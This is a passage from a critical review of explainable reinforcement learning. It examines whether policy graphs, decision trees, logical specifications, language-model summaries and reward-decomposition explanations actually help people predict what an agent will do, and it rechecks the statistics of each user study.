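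A percentage on an arrow can therefore mean that the agent chooses at random, or that the node combines states in which the agent reliably does different things. A more detailed graph could make the next move certain in the second case, but no summary could in the first. Liu and colleagues attribute the mixed actions at the bottom of the *Mountain Car* valley to a random policy, but the percentages would look the same if the agent's choice depended on the car's exact speed.

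### How well people read CAPS graphs

The abstracts of both papers report that people interpreted the agent's policy accurately 80% of the time with a CAPS graph, compared with 10% for the next best method. An interpretation counted as accurate only if the person identified both the current state and the agent's next action.

Liu and colleagues recruited 163 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw one of three hand-picked still pictures from *Mountain Car*. Some workers saw no graph, and the others saw a CAPS graph, a graph made by Topin and Veloso's method, or one made by Zahavy and colleagues' 2016 method, which illustrates its nodes with pictures. The last two kinds of graph had no labels in words.

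People with a graph first chose the node that matched the picture. The researchers then told them the correct node and asked what the agent would probably do next. They could see the graph during both questions.

| Graph | Answers | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | | 3% | |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
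| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The table covers all the answers, and its last column gives 70% and 16% rather than the headline figures of 80% and 10%. A more detailed table by McCalmon and colleagues shows that the headline figures come only from the 20 people in each group who took the longest. Of those, 16 got both answers right with CAPS and 2 with Zahavy's graph. Selecting the slowest answers raised the score for CAPS and lowered the score for its closest rival. When all the answers are counted, CAPS still has a large and statistically significant lead. The number of participants is less clear, because the 2022 paper reports 120 workers but has the same 163 answers in its table.

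This study mostly tested whether people can read a graph. They were told the correct node, so they only had to find the most likely arrow leading out of it. Without that help, the 22% who chose the wrong node would have been reading the wrong arrows. The study doesn't show whether people could predict the agent's actions without the graph in front of them, or in a situation that no node covered. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that still pictures leave out information such as velocity, which the CAPS labels describe.

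People without a graph scored 3%, well below the 33% or so they would have scored by choosing blindly among the three actions. Nearly all of them must have made the same mistake, probably expecting the car to accelerate towards the flag. The researchers chose *Mountain Car* because its solution is counterintuitive. The result is good evidence that a graph can correct a mistaken expectation, but the gain of 84 percentage points would probably be smaller in a task where common sense is more useful. People who used Topin and Veloso's graph did no better than chance, although they did better than the group with no graph.

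CAPS's advantage may also come more from its descriptions of the nodes than from how it groups states. Only one of the 39 people given Topin and Veloso's graph found the correct node, which is unsurprising because its nodes have no descriptions. A fairer test of the grouping would give all three graphs equally good descriptions.

Liu and colleagues measured fidelity over about 2,000 steps in each environment and averaged the results over ten graphs for each method. They give the results in bar charts without exact figures, and describe CAPS as better than or comparable to the other methods in every environment except *Cliffworld*. There, the agent was so predictable that Topin and Veloso's method could memorise its actions. "Comparable" is too vague to show how much of the human result in *Mountain Car* was due to fidelity.

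### Asking CAPS about alternatives

For the 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues added two numbers to each node, the expected number of steps to the goal and the probability of failure. They also built a tool that let people ask what would happen if the agent took a different action. They sent the tool to students at Wake Forest University and report results from 51 people for a grid world and 44 for *Mountain Car*.

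With the graph on screen, people answered questions about how many steps the agent would need, how likely it was to fail from the start, and what it would do at a particular node. They answered the action question correctly 96% of the time in the grid world and 98% in *Mountain Car*. That question named the node, so it again tested whether people could read an arrow. There was no comparison group.

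Participants found the number of steps harder, with 61% right in the grid world and 80% in *Mountain Car*. Liu and colleagues think many people counted squares in the picture of the grid world instead of looking up the number. People who started out confident seemed especially likely to ignore the graph and rely on their own idea of the task.

According to the paper's abstract, 68.2% of users became more confident that they understood the agent. But in its tables, confidence rose for 48% of people and fell for 18% in *Mountain Car*, and rose for 29% and fell for 20% in the grid world. Either way, confidence ratings are weak evidence of understanding, as in the *Ms. Pac-Man* study.

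### Summaries of several agents

If several agents work together, a separate policy graph for each can mislead people about what the team does. Suppose two robots are at the scene of an accident. In 45% of episodes, robot 1 rescues the victim while robot 2 fights the fire. In the other 55%, robot 1 fights the fire while robot 2 either rescues the victim (30%) or clears an obstacle (25%). Fighting the fire is the most common task for each robot, so two graphs side by side would suggest that they usually fight it together, although they never do.

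In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026; online November 2025) address this problem with diagrams of whole episodes. Each node is a task, marked with the robots that completed it, and an arrow means one task came before another. If one robot does A and then C, while another does B and then helps with C, the diagram has arrows from A and B to C but none between A and B. The robots act without a shared clock, so the order of A and B is unknown.

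These diagrams are much smaller than policy graphs. With four robots and 19 tasks in a warehouse, the diagram had 20 nodes, compared with 1,274 for separate graphs adapted from CAPS. But each diagram describes a single episode, while the graphs cover 100. In the largest search-and-rescue setting, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so three diagrams would cover 3% of the recorded episodes.

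Readers can also mistake a coincidental order of tasks for a required one. The algorithm draws an arrow whenever a robot finishes one task and then another, even if the robot could have done them in the opposite order. The diagram accurately shows what happened in that episode, but readers can't tell from it what the robots must do in the next one.

Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries on 20 people, who each used both methods. For the new method, participants saw the three most frequent plans from 100 episodes, each as a table of tasks and robots with a list of rules about the order of tasks, rather than the diagrams themselves. For the comparison, they saw the separate graphs with each robot's most likely sequence highlighted. They answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another.

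People answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs, a statistically significant difference. They took about as long with both methods. They rated the new summaries significantly higher on completeness, but not on the other six qualities: how well they felt they understood the robots, how satisfied they were, and how detailed, useful for action, reliable and trustworthy they found the summaries. The result for completeness is uncertain, because if the two methods were equally good on all seven qualities and the ratings were independent, there would still be about a 30% chance of at least one significant difference.

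The people who used the new summaries did better but didn't strongly prefer them, even though they had learned their scores before rating the summaries. Boggess and colleagues suggest that the flowchart style of the separate graphs was more familiar. The questions were about the team's plans, which only the new summaries described directly. Nobody had to predict a robot's next move, and the study had no group without a summary.

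In a second study, 21 people used explanations that answered questions about when robots do a task, why they don't do it in a given situation, and what they do afterwards. The program that generates the explanations compares episodes to find conditions that separate successes from failures. If it can't determine whether another task came first, it lists that other task as one that "may" be necessary. The baseline listed only conditions that it treated as certain.

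Here the new method did significantly better on all three kinds of question and all seven ratings, and the differences in accuracy were very large. Part of the reason is probably that the questions closely matched the explanations. For example, one explanation listed the tasks that would or might follow when a robot checked some stairs, and people then had to select the tasks that could follow. People with the baseline had no such list to copy from.

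The "why not" questions came closer to testing prediction. People saw a map on which a robot had failed and an explanation of the failure, then judged whether the robot would succeed on another map. This made them apply the explanation to a new situation, but they could still see the explanation and only had to predict a task's outcome. It is also unclear how well the method would work for larger teams. In the warehouse with 19 tasks, an explanation of when robots do a task had 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

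*Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pandya, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler summary for people who work with robots. The summary showed landmarks, the states that every successful run of a strategy passes through, with short descriptions written by a language model. People who saw these summaries explored more of the possible strategies and worked more efficiently with new robot partners. The study measured teamwork, so it is unclear whether the summaries helped people predict individual actions.

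### Decision trees

Rules can describe a policy without showing the order of events. A decision tree is a set of nested questions that lead to an action. To make one, a researcher records what the agent does in many states and trains the tree to output the same actions.

Someone who can look at a decision tree while predicting doesn't have to remember all of it. A tree with ten levels can have 1,024 endings, but a reader has to answer only ten questions to predict one action. Each question is another chance to make a mistake, though. A person who answers each question correctly 98% of the time will get all ten right about 82% of the time, compared with 94% for three questions.

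Suppose the ten-level tree always matches the agent. If we ignore correct predictions that come from misreading a tree, cutting it to three levels would improve people's predictions only if the short tree still matched the agent in at least 87% of states, because 0.94 × 0.87 is about 0.82. Even below that figure, the short tree might be better for someone who has to learn the rule and then watch the agent without looking at the tree.

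The questions in a tree are exact, but people can't always answer them by looking at the screen. They may see that a car is moving slowly, but not whether its speed is above 0.02. CAPS also forms its groups with a decision tree, then replaces the exact limits with users' words such as "slowly" and "quickly". Liu and colleagues concede that these words are subjective. Two people could agree on what the car is doing and still choose different nodes.

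A decision tree also leaves out what happens after an action, so someone who wants to predict several steps has to work out each new state and go through the tree again. Liu and colleagues argue that policy graphs are easier to interpret than trees because they show both the agent's choices and their consequences. Their user study didn't test that claim because it had no decision-tree group.

### Checking behaviour from logical specifications

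A logical specification sets limits on an agent's behaviour without naming each action. Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a formal language for conditions that have to hold over time. An invented specification for a game of capture the flag could be

G[0, 20] (distance to opponent ≥ 2) and F[0, 30] (agent has the flag).

G means "at every step in this period" and F means "at some step in this period". The agent has to stay at least two squares from its opponent for the first 20 steps and get the flag within 30. An agent could satisfy both conditions and still get caught at step 25, even though the conditions sound sensible.

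A reader can predict an action from a policy graph just by finding the right node, but checking a specification means considering all the behaviour it allows and looking for a case that ends badly. Someone approving an agent before release may need to do this kind of check.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, whether sets of STL constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a grid-world version of capture the flag. On average, people were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing "valid" or "invalid" at random would be right half the time.

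People were also biased towards saying that a specification was valid, so they were significantly more accurate on valid specifications than on invalid ones. Suppose that valid and invalid specifications are equally common, and that people correctly judge 60% of the valid ones and 30% of the invalid ones. Their average accuracy is 45%, as in the study, but they approve 70% of the invalid specifications, which would let the agent fail or come to harm.

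Familiarity with formal methods and level of education also significantly affected accuracy. Siu and colleagues recommend improving how specifications are presented and training people to check them, then testing whether either helps before claiming that specifications are interpretable. The person who has to approve a specification can overlook dangerous behaviour it permits, even if the specification is mathematically exact and a computer can check whether an agent obeys it.

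## Do written summaries of a policy improve prediction?

A written summary can state a pattern directly, as a diagram or a set of rules does, without making readers follow arrows or formal notation. Earlier programs that explained policies in prose filled in fixed templates, but a language model can write freely about almost any behaviour described to it. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used a language model to summarise reinforcement learning agents. (This is Sahar Admoni, not the Henny Admoni who worked on the delivery robot studies.) A larger team extended the work in *From Actions to Words*, presented at a conference in May 2026.

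### How SySLLM writes a summary

The name stands for "Synthesized Summary using LLMs" (large language models). The main example is *Unlock*, a grid world where the agent has 70 steps to find a key and open a locked door. The method has five steps.

1. Record the agent playing 50 episodes.
2. Turn each step into words. A program called a captioner describes what the agent observes, such as a locked door ahead and a key to the left, and what it does, such as "move forward". Each entry also includes the episode, the step number and the reward so far.
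3. Give the whole record to a language model with a prompt. The prompt describes the task and lists what to look for, including recurring patterns, efficiency, differences between episodes, and how far the agent can see.
4. Generate ten summaries, because the model writes something different each time.
5. Choose one. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program averages the ten lists, ranks the summaries by their distance from the average, and keeps the fifth closest.

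If φ(Tᵢ) is the embedding of summary i, the average embedding is c = (φ(T₁) + … + φ(T₁₀)) / 10, and the distance from summary i to that average is dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖.

Admoni and colleagues chose the summary fifth closest to the average as a compromise, because the closest ones tended to make general statements while those further away described particular situations in detail. But distance from the average doesn't measure accuracy. If all ten summaries contain the same false claim, the chosen one will too, and it may also contain a false claim that the other nine don't.

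The captioner also limits what a summary can contain, much as the user's statements limit the labels in a CAPS graph. If the captions left out whether the corridor agent had the key, the language model would have no basis for explaining why the agent sometimes goes left from square 3 and sometimes right.

The language model receives only a record of the agent's behaviour, not the agent's neural network or Q-values. Researchers can therefore easily apply the method to any agent they can record and caption, whereas HIGHLIGHTS needs Q-values to pick its clips. It also means any reasons the summary gives for the agent's behaviour are inferences.

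### Longer episodes in Crafter

*Crafter* is a survival game similar to *Minecraft* in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights zombies. The team summarised two agents from five episodes each. One had learned to collect resources, and the other acted at random. The captions describe the agent's inventory, health and surroundings at every step, so even one episode can be too long for the language model to process at once.

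The program therefore divides the record into pieces that fit, has the model summarise each piece, and then has it summarise the summaries. If the combined summaries are still too long, it repeats the process.

The final summary can't include details that the first stage leaves out. Suppose an agent eats only when it has almost run out of food, which happens once or twice per episode. If each episode summary omits this as minor, the final summary can't report that it happened in all five episodes. The prompt for combining *Crafter* episodes also asks for the variance in the agent's actions between episodes, which the model can calculate only if the episode summaries include action counts.

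*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar procedure on a much larger scale. A language model shortens each record from about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 10,000, then combines 36 of these summaries into one of about 10,000, an overall reduction of 180 to 1. The summaries are used to suggest hypotheses about how agents change during training. Omissions matter less for that purpose than for predicting what an agent will do.

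### Checking the summaries against experts

Six graduate students who had trained reinforcement learning agents helped evaluate a language model's summaries of eight agents. For each agent, three of the students each watched a video of about two minutes and wrote a summary, following instructions similar to the model's prompt. The researchers then divided both sets of summaries into key points, each making one claim about the agent's behaviour. They compared the points by hand, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match.

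Recall measures how much of an expert's summary the generated one covers. If an expert made six points, and the generated summary matches four of them fully and one partly, its recall is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Precision measures what share of the generated points the experts support. To calculate it, the researchers asked the experts to judge the generated points that were missing from their own summaries.

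Mean recall was 0.840 and mean precision was 0.839. The experts gave identical scores 70% of the time, and Gwet's AC1, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.72. Correcting for chance can't normally raise an agreement score, so the researchers may have calculated the two figures differently, perhaps by giving credit for near agreement in one of them.

Some of the scores behind these averages differ widely. Recall was lowest, at 0.687, for an *Unlock* agent trained to open the door in as few steps as possible. The scores from its three experts were 0.500, 0.643 and 0.917, so the generated summary missed half of what one of them had noticed.

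*From Actions to Words* interprets the precision score as a sign of minimal hallucination, meaning that the language model invented few false claims. But in a summary with 12 points, a precision of 0.839 could mean that two points had no support or that four had only partial support, and readers wouldn't know which ones to ignore.

Precision is also an imperfect measure of fidelity. The experts saw two minutes of video, while the language model had a record of 50 episodes for most agents, so the experts may have rejected true claims about rare behaviour. They may also have accepted false claims that sounded plausible. The researchers did not use the summaries to predict the agents' actions and count how often the predictions were right.

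They did compare some claims with performance figures. For example, they cited the *Unlock* agent's 93% success rate and short episodes to support the claim that it turns towards the nearest key or door. But an agent could succeed just as often without that habit, so the figures are weak evidence for it.

### Invented claims and uninformative ones

In *Crossing*, an agent has to get past walls to reach a green goal. All three experts rejected the summary's claim that the agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The agent has no action for checking, so the language model may have treated the walls mentioned in the captions as things the agent had looked for. The claim probably wouldn't lead readers to predict a wrong move, but it could make them think the agent is more careful than it is.

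The full summary of the *Unlock* agent from the expert check contains a simpler mistake. It refers to 70 episodes, although the researchers recorded 50. The prompt gives 70 as the maximum number of steps in an episode, so the model probably confused the two numbers. The summary also reports no evidence of the agent getting stuck. If the agent failed as often in those 50 episodes as it did in testing, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of them ended after 70 steps with the door still closed.

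Other claims are true but don't help readers tell agents apart. This agent sees a seven-by-seven area, while a second *Unlock* agent sees only three by three. In both summaries, the agent's decisions are "heavily influenced by its immediate field of vision". The prompt asked about the field of vision and suggested that the agent might not see the whole grid, so unsurprisingly both summaries mention it. The second summary also includes the more useful claim that the agent reacts only to nearby objects.

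The summary of the random *Crafter* agent is misleading about how predictable the agent is. One point, headed "Predictable Behavior", describes the agent's ineffective habits as consistent across episodes. The agent does reliably perform badly, but it chooses uniformly among the game's 17 actions, so nobody could predict its next action more than about 6% of the time. Yet this summary had the highest precision of all eight, at 0.929, which shows that experts can agree with a general description of an agent that is of no use for predicting its next move.

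Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues argue that a language model's explanation of an agent has to match the agent's behaviour and be consistent with how the environment works. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026), they propose checking this by extracting rules from the text and evaluating whether they are correct. For instance, a program could turn "the agent fetches the key before it approaches the door" into "without the key, go left" and compare that rule with what the corridor agent does in each state. This would catch many false claims about actions, but it would be much harder to extract a rule from the *Unlock* summary's claim that the agent's variability might indicate "a level of exploration or randomness".

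### Comparing text with video

For the user study, the researchers recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 192, after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished implausibly quickly. Participants learned the rules of *Unlock* and passed a quiz. The study used three agents:

| Agent | Behaviour | Success rate | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Trained to open the door quickly, sees a seven-by-seven area | 93% | 20 |
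| Short-sighted | Trained to open the door quickly, sees a three-by-three area | 77% | 44 |
| Random | Chooses every action at random | 0% | 70 |

In the first task, each participant watched two minutes of full episodes of either the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent. They then rated a written summary of that agent and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of 20 decisive moments. Half saw the text first and half saw the video first.

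People rated the text higher on all eight qualities in the questionnaire, including clarity, completeness and accuracy. The average difference was about as large as its standard deviation and is extremely unlikely to be due to chance. When asked which summary was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour, 75.5% chose the text. The average strength of preference was 5.97 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant indifference.

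Many participants liked that the text interpreted the behaviour for them. One wrote that the agent seemed to turn at random corners in the video and that "the summary explains why". Another thought the summary had revealed the agent's code, including a strategy of always turning right at a wall. The agent had no such code. A trained neural network controlled it, and the "right-wall method" was the language model's description of its behaviour. The description could still help people predict the agent if it usually turns right, but someone who thinks the rule is part of a program won't expect exceptions.

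In the second task, agent identification, participants saw a summary and chose which of three 20-second videos showed the same agent. They answered one question about each agent and rated their confidence. Each participant saw only one type of summary, either text or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos.

| Agent in the summary | Odds ratio between formats | p-value for accuracy | p-value for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
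| Goal-directed | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Short-sighted | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.0008 |

Both groups did better than the one in three expected from guessing, and none of the differences in accuracy between text and video was statistically significant. The odds ratios fall on both sides of 1 (the value if both groups had done equally well), so neither format was ahead on all three questions.

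People who read the text were significantly more confident about the short-sighted agent, and this result would remain significant after correcting for testing three questions. The text may have improved their accuracy by too little for the study to detect, or it may only have made them feel more certain.

### What the identification test can and can't support

The results don't establish Admoni and colleagues' conclusion that people did "equally well or better" with text at identifying agents. If the participants were divided evenly, each group had 96 people. When about 70% of answers are right, a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 19 percentage points, but would miss a difference of 10 points about two times in three. The odds ratio of 0.58 could correspond, for example, to 84% accuracy in one group and 90% in the other. To show that text and video are about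 equally good, the researchers would have had to choose a difference they considered negligible and show that the actual difference was smaller, as Shymanski's team did for satisfaction in the Social Security study.

What participants saw in the first task would also tend to reduce any difference between text and video. Everyone had already seen both formats for one agent, along with two minutes of that agent's full episodes. Half of the participants therefore knew the goal-directed agent before they had to identify it, and the other half knew the short-sighted one.

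The task may have been harder for people who read the text. People with a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video could look for similar movements in the three short videos, while readers had to imagine how the movements described would look on screen. If the two groups really did equally well, that would count somewhat in favour of text.

However, the three agents were easy to tell apart. One usually opened the door quickly, one took more than twice as long, and one wandered and almost never succeeded. A description of efficient or aimless behaviour could be enough to choose the right video. The study did not test whether participants could distinguish similar agents, such as two that both open the door 93% of the time but search for the key differently.

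Nobody had to predict an action, and being able to identify an agent from its summary doesn't mean being able to predict what it will do next. The random agent's summary describes unstructured behaviour, repeated toggling of doors, and picking up keys only to drop them again. Someone could use this summary to identify the agent correctly every time, but would predict its next action correctly only 17% of the time, because the agent chooses among six actions with equal probability.

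The summaries of the trained agents contain some predictions. If the goal-directed agent can see a key, readers will expect it to turn towards the key. The summary is much less useful when no key is in view and the agent has to search. According to the summary, the agent turns towards open paths when it meets a wall, but a reader still has to guess which way it will turn if both sides are open. The short-sighted agent's "right-wall method" would answer that question, provided the agent really follows it. Testing action predictions separately in each of these situations could show where the summaries help.

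### The researchers' case for text

*From Actions to Words* mainly argues that text can combine evidence from many episodes into one account of the agent's strategy. Text can describe patterns that no single clip contains, such as how often an agent succeeds or which tasks it usually fails at. According to the summary of the trained *Crafter* agent, for example, the agent reliably collects wood and stone and makes basic tools, but struggles with more advanced achievements and manages its food inconsistently. A viewer would have to watch many episodes to learn this.

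This is a good argument for using text to describe an agent's general abilities, but a weaker one for using it to predict individual actions, because summarising removes the details of particular situations. Readers told that an agent "manages its food inconsistently" can infer that it may go hungry, but not when. Written summaries also still require a choice about what to include. Researchers can inspect the rule that selects clips for a demonstration summary, whereas in a generated summary the language model selects which patterns to mention, guided by a prompt that the researchers refined by trial and error.

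Admoni and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their captioner relies on complete information from a simulator, and a real robot would need reliable software to describe what its cameras see. A language model can process only so much text at once, which limits how well it can find long-term patterns and rare behaviour. The model may also invent explanations, particularly for unusual behaviour. Admoni and colleagues expect newer models to reduce these problems. The summaries in the study came from gpt-4-turbo, which OpenAI first released in 2023. A current model might well write more accurate summaries, but that wouldn't show how well people can use them to predict an agent.

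The researchers suggest attaching clips to each pattern that the language model describes. A reader who doubted that an agent follows the right-hand wall could then watch it do so, and a claim with no matching clip would look suspicious. The clips would also need to show exceptions, because a program can find a few examples of almost any habit in 50 episodes. The researchers also propose letting users ask questions, including what the agent would do in a new situation. The language model would then be predicting the agent's behavior, and the user would have to decide whether to trust the prediction.

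### Have later studies tested action prediction?

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published study in which people read a generated prose summary of a whole policy and then predicted the agent's actions. The closest recent work tests something slightly different.

*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) describes a policy that controls many characters in a game, each with a written persona. In a small pilot study, 30 people read sequences of actions, given as brief labels, and chose which of two persona descriptions had produced each sequence. They were right in 612 of 900 judgements (68%), where guessing would give 50%. This is agent identification again, except that people started from the behaviour and chose the text. The descriptions were instructions to the policy, written before it acted, rather than summaries of what it did.

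The results were more mixed than the average suggests. At least 80% of people chose the right persona description for 15 of the 30 sequences, but fewer than 40% did for five others. The researchers blame the brief action labels, which leave out much of what the characters do, and present the study as a reason to show people richer recordings. The policy may also not have expressed some of the personas clearly. In either case, a plausible description can lead most readers to expect the wrong behaviour, and this would be easy to miss in a study that reported only average accuracy.

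Boggess and colleagues tested tables and lists of rules on people. These are closer to written policy summaries, but a program generated them in a fixed format, and participants did not have to predict a robot's next move.

A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could give one group a written summary, another group clips, and a third nothing, then ask everyone what the agent will do in states that neither the text nor the clips cover. They could also replace familiar objects with abstract symbols, as Narayan did. In that study, people learned about robots from examples and predicted their actions in new environments, where yellow squares stood for mud and green hexagons for recharging stations. The symbols kept people from relying on what they already knew about mud. This precaution would be especially useful with text, because readers of a summary that mentions keys and locked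 doors can use common sense to guess what the agent will do, and their correct guesses could be mistaken for an effect of the summary.

*Translate Policy to Language* (Yang et al., 2026) found that human and language-model evaluators predicted agents' decisions more accurately with written explanations from its new method than with those from existing training methods. The explanations seem to concern particular decisions, so the result doesn't show whether a summary of the whole policy would have the same effect.

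## Do explanations of single decisions help people predict later ones?

Several studies have tested whether explanations of single decisions help people predict an agent's next action, which nobody seems to have done for prose summaries of a whole policy. Whether these explanations help depends on what people can reuse when predicting later decisions. For example, someone who hears that a robot turned left to avoid some stairs can look out for stairs in the next room, but they would learn nothing about its next choice from hearing that left had the higher Q-value.

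### How the explanations are made

Reward decomposition shows how much each kind of reward counted towards an action. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each kind, adds them up, and takes the action with the highest sum:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Take the delivery robot that loses 1 point for each move and 3 for driving through mud, and suppose it earns 20 for delivering its parcel. Without discounting, its choice at the edge of the mud might look like this:

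| Action | Moves | Mud | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the mud | −6 | −3 | 20 | 11 |
| Go round it | −8 | 0 | 20 | 12 |

The robot goes around the mud because driving through it would lose 3 points, while the two extra moves lose only 2. From the totals alone, a reader would learn only that the robot slightly prefers the detour. With the separate figures, they can also predict what it will do when the detour takes four extra moves. Those moves would lose 4 points, more than the mud would, so the robot should drive through the mud.

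Researchers usually draw these figures as bars. The agent chooses using the same numbers, so the bars describe its choice faithfully even when its estimates are wrong.

Causal explanations trace an action through its effects to the agent's goal. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) produced them for an agent playing a simplified version of the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The researchers draw a graph by hand of which quantities in the game affect which others, and label the arrows with the agent's actions. A program then learns the strength of each effect while the agent trains. To explain why the agent builds a supply depot, the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards and reports the action's first effect and the final rewards. The resulting explanation is that the agent builds the depot to have more of them,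 because its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

A contrastive explanation answers "why this and not that?" In the same game, someone might ask why the agent didn't build a barracks. The program works out the conditions under which the agent would have built one and compares them with the current state. In Madumal and colleagues' example, the agent has one supply depot and would need three. But the explanation people read includes only the agent's goal of having more depots. If it included the number three, they could predict when the agent would switch to building barracks.

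### What people learn from reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. They built a small strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map. The agent gained points for harming enemies and lost points if it or its friends took damage. One group saw only the agent's moves and the score. The other groups also saw reward bars, saliency maps, or both.

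At each of 14 decisions, people predicted the agent's target and then saw what it did, along with any explanation. Each explanation came after the prediction, so if the explanations helped, people should have got better at predicting later decisions.

No group showed any sign of improving, and accuracy depended heavily on the situation. At four of the decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right, so explanations could add little. At two others, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. At one of these two, everyone who had only reward bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues think these participants needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health affected its choice.

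Reward bars may have helped people predict one decision, in which the agent ignored a tank that was threatening a friend and attacked elsewhere. Of the 19 people counted as predicting this, 13 had seen reward bars. But about half of all participants had seen them, so even if the bars had no effect, there was about an 8% chance that 13 or more of the 19 would have seen them.

At three of the 14 decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to information overload. People with both explanations ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, and some complained that they couldn't find the main factor among the maps and bars. The pattern could still be luck, because if explanations made no difference and the decisions were independent, this ordering would appear at three or more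 of the 14 about one time in ten.

The explanations had a clearer effect on how people described the agent at the end. People who had seen both kinds gave significantly better accounts of its method than those who had seen neither. Eight people, all of whom had seen reward bars, also noticed a flaw in the agent's estimates. These included heavy penalties for harming its friends even when it was attacking enemies. The agent had sometimes chosen targets at random during training, and the estimates it learned still allowed for such accidents. After training, it seemed never to attack a friend if it had another option, so someone could have predicted its targets perfectly without discovering the flaw.

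Septon, Huber and colleagues combined reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). They ran one experiment with 127 people and a simulated highway, and another with 159 people and *Ms. Pac-Man*. In both, participants saw moments chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars. Participants then judged which of two kinds of reward, such as speed and staying in the right-hand lane, the agent prioritized, or whether it gave both equal priority.

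The reward bars helped more than HIGHLIGHTS did. They significantly improved accuracy in both environments, regardless of how the moments were chosen. HIGHLIGHTS significantly improved accuracy only in *Ms. Pac-Man*, and only for people without reward bars. Among people with the bars, the choice of moments made no significant difference overall.

Septon and colleagues think combining policy summaries with explanations of single decisions may help when an agent's priorities are close together. One of their highway agents, for example, received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. For a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent, the close priorities were eating ghosts and eating ordinary dots.

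| Information | Highway agent | *Ms. Pac-Man* agent |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS and reward bars | 55% | 31% |
| Random moments and reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS only | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments only | 18% | 12% |

These differences are suggestive at best, because the uncertainty ranges for the top two rows overlap in both columns. Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%, so even the best groups did no better than chance on the *Ms. Pac-Man* agent. HIGHLIGHTS seems to have weakened people's mistaken impression without giving them the right one.

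The task also suited reward bars unusually well, as the researchers acknowledge, because people could often answer by looking for the tallest bar. The groups with bars saw still images while the others saw videos, which may also have affected the results. At most, the experiments show that people can combine explanations of five or eight decisions into a rough ranking of an agent's priorities. Predicting an action may also require knowing how much more one priority matters than another, as with the delivery robot's detours.

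### Explanations that name a cause

Madumal and colleagues tested prediction directly in their *StarCraft II* study. They recruited 120 people online and split them into four groups of 30. The first group got causal explanations, the second got a version with more detailed graphs, the third learned only which quantities an action was likely to increase, and the fourth saw video without explanations. People in the explanation groups watched five clips and asked why the agent had or hadn't taken particular actions. Everyone then watched eight new clips and chose what they thought the agent would do next.

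A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned none. The causal group averaged 10.90 out of 16 and the video group 8.53. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, which makes these averages hard to interpret. When the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", however, the averages hardly changed, so people must rarely have chosen it. The new averages can be converted into the share of correct predictions:

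| Explanation | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Causal | 68% |
| Causal, more detailed | 63% |
| Quantities an action increases | 56% |
| None | 53% |

The first group did significantly better than the last two. The group with detailed graphs did not, so adding detail to a causal explanation may have reduced its benefit. People who asked more questions didn't score higher.

The researchers also had a program predict the agent's actions from the causal model, and its best version was right 94.7% of the time. The program and the participants took different tests, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the participants' 68%. Still, the participants' accuracy was probably limited more by how much of the model they saw and understood than by how accurately the model represented the agent.

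*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) presents a contrastive method that doesn't need a hand-drawn graph. While the agent trains, a separate model for each source of reward or danger learns how strongly that source influences each state. If a user expected the agent to go up but it went down, the program simulates both routes and compares the average influences along them. It might then explain that going up would take the agent near some stairs, and that going down "feels safer".

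In a test of the method, 81 people recruited online had to predict whether an agent would go up or down to reach a green square. Some coloured shapes were dangerous, but people didn't know which. Whichever route a person predicted first, the program made the shape on it dangerous, so everyone started with a mistake to learn from. The same kind of shape stayed dangerous in two new layouts.

| Explanation | First new layout | Second new layout | Both |
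|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| Heatmap of Q-values | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| None | 75% | 70% | 55% |

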